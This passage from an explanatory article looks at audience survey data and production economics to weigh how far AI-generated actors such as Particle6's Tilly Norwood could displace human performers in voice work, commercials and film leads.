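Voice work is exposed for a similar reason. In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), a survey of 1,106 American adults, 42% called AI narration acceptable and 39% unacceptable. For dubbing a film into other languages, 52% accepted AI and 27% did not, so voice actors can't count on audiences to object. Famous actors can profit from the change, as Matthew McConaughey has by investing in ElevenLabs and working with it on a copy of his voice, TheWrap reported. But producers have less reason to license a voice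 listeners don't recognise when a synthetic one will do.

In July 2026, Particle6's tools could generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time. That is longer than most shots in a feature film and as long as a typical television commercial, so a company could make a whole advertisement without having to keep a face consistent for 90 minutes. The union's commercials contract removes most of the saving from using an AI actor, but many advertisers have not signed it.

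National Research Group and TheWrap expect AI presenters to appear first on niche channels and small free streaming services, and they mention a start-up that publishes thousands of AI-hosted podcasts every week. Few of those podcasts would have earned enough to pay a human host, so most of them didn't take work from one.

### What viewers say about AI actors

The best-known figure on audiences comes from the same survey, which covered 3,500 American entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 in November 2025. Asked when AI actors would give a performance "comparable in quality to that of a human", 56% of respondents said never, 7% said they already did, 25% expected them to at some point and 12% did not know.

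The 56% figure is a forecast about technology and doesn't measure what people will watch. People may enjoy an AI comedy even if they believe software will never match Meryl Streep, or refuse to watch one on principle even if they think the software is already good enough.

YouGov polled adults in early October 2025, days after the row over Tilly Norwood began. It found that 53% would be less interested in watching a live-action film if it included an AI-generated character, 6% would be more interested, and 26% said it would make no difference. The rest were unsure. In the same poll, 65% said it was unacceptable for an AI character to play a role that a human would normally play, and 18% said it was acceptable.

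Viewers object much less to AI in general. When National Research Group and TheWrap asked about a film that AI had helped create, 36% were less interested and 28% more interested. The other 36% chose an option that combined "no impact" with having no interest anyway, so that figure doesn't cleanly measure indifference. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found the same pattern, with people most uncomfortable with AI that replaces actors and, on balance, comfortable with AI in effects and animation. Van der Velden would benefit if viewers thought of her character as animation, but so far they seem to think of it as a replacement for actors.

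Young people may not be easier to win over. In the YouGov survey, 76% of adults under 30 found an AI character in a human role unacceptable, compared with 56% of those aged 30 to 44. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) reported in July that willingness to engage with AI-assisted media varied most among young people.

The character's videos are a poor test of demand. Critics found the early ones rough. In March 2026, van der Velden acknowledged this to TheWrap and said people would see the character acting within a couple of months, but the studio has kept its test scenes with a Hollywood director private. The public videos are short and free, and many people watched them because of the controversy, so even a large number of views would not show that anyone would pay to see the character for 90 minutes.

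### What viewers might do

People often judge work more harshly when they think AI made it, a bias Hume describes in studies across several art forms. *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, in Scientific American, reports a survey in which Harvard researchers asked people to name a favourite work and then imagine learning that AI had made all of it. About 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings would not change. Since people had chosen works they already loved, those who would like them less were objecting to the lack of a human maker rather than to the quality.

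People may not act on their stated objections to AI work. In a 2025 experiment, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College gave more than 650 people the opening of a short story written by ChatGPT. They told half the readers that AI wrote it and the other half that a human did. Readers who thought it was by AI rated it lower, but they were just as willing to give up time and money to read the ending. About 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story. The experiment tested writing rather than acting, so the result may not carry over to an AI lead, and no published experiment appears to have tested one in a full-length film.

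Viewers also can't object to AI they don't notice. Duke University points out that some uses of AI in visual effects began before audiences were aware of them, and only 41% of adults in the YouGov survey thought they could spot an AI character in a live-action film. *Misaligned* could not benefit from this, because its publicity depends on people knowing that Tilly Norwood is AI. But its openness might help. According to Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026), Hub Entertainment Research found that acceptance depends heavily on how transparently producers use AI.

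A producer can afford to put viewers off only if the AI lead saves enough money. The table is for a hypothetical film that would cost $10 million and earn its producer $12 million with a human lead. Its figures are based on the assumption that the 53% who told YouGov they would be less interested account for 53% of that income.

| Saving from using an AI lead | Income the producer can afford to lose | Share of put-off viewers who would have to stay away to cancel the saving |
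|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (an unknown actor's pay) | 2.5% | 5% |
| $2 million | 17% | 31% |
| $5 million (half the budget) | 42% | 79% |

If the AI lead really halved the budget, it would pay off even if three-quarters of those viewers stayed at home. If it saved only the actor's pay, the producer would lose money once one in twenty did. Particle6 advertises the case in the bottom row, but a producer already using AI for everything else would face a choice closer to the top row. On these figures, viewers' reluctance to watch AI leads protects work for unknown lead actors quite well, provided producers believe the surveys.

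Curiosity could bring people to the first such film anyway, but later AI leads will get less free publicity, and eventually none. The Japanese games company Square tried something similar in 2001 with *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*. Its heroine, Aki Ross, was a realistic computer-generated woman whom the studio hoped to cast in other films as a digital actress. The film cost about $137 million and took in about $85 million. Square closed the studio, and Aki Ross was not cast in another film. AI characters are now much cheaper to make, so a flop would not necessarily end attempts to use them as leads.

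Dislike could also fade as people get used to AI characters, but there was little sign of that in 2025. Luminate found that interest in AI-written films and shows fell in every generation between May and November.

### How each side can use this evidence

AI leads have taken almost no work from actors so far, but the actors union still has good reason to worry. The first losses would come in crowd scenes, narration and advertisements, where the savings are clearest and viewers mind least. Actors pay their rent with these jobs between better ones, and a gradual loss would be hard to see while production is shrinking for other reasons. Particle6 intends to create up to 40 more AI characters, according to IBTimes UK, and unlike a human actor, each could appear in any number of productions at once. If the union waited to bargain until the harm was visible in employment figures, the jobs would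 already be gone.

Particle6 can cite the same surveys in its defence. If most viewers dislike AI characters in human roles, producers have a commercial reason to keep casting humans in those roles, and characters like Tilly Norwood will mostly appear in films written for AI characters. The studio can also argue that actors are short of work mainly because companies are making fewer films and shows, and that cheaper production might help reverse this decline.

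This defence holds only if the character does not become too popular. If *Misaligned* were a hit, other producers would learn that audiences will pay to see an AI lead, and those producers have given actors no assurance about which roles they would fill with AI characters.
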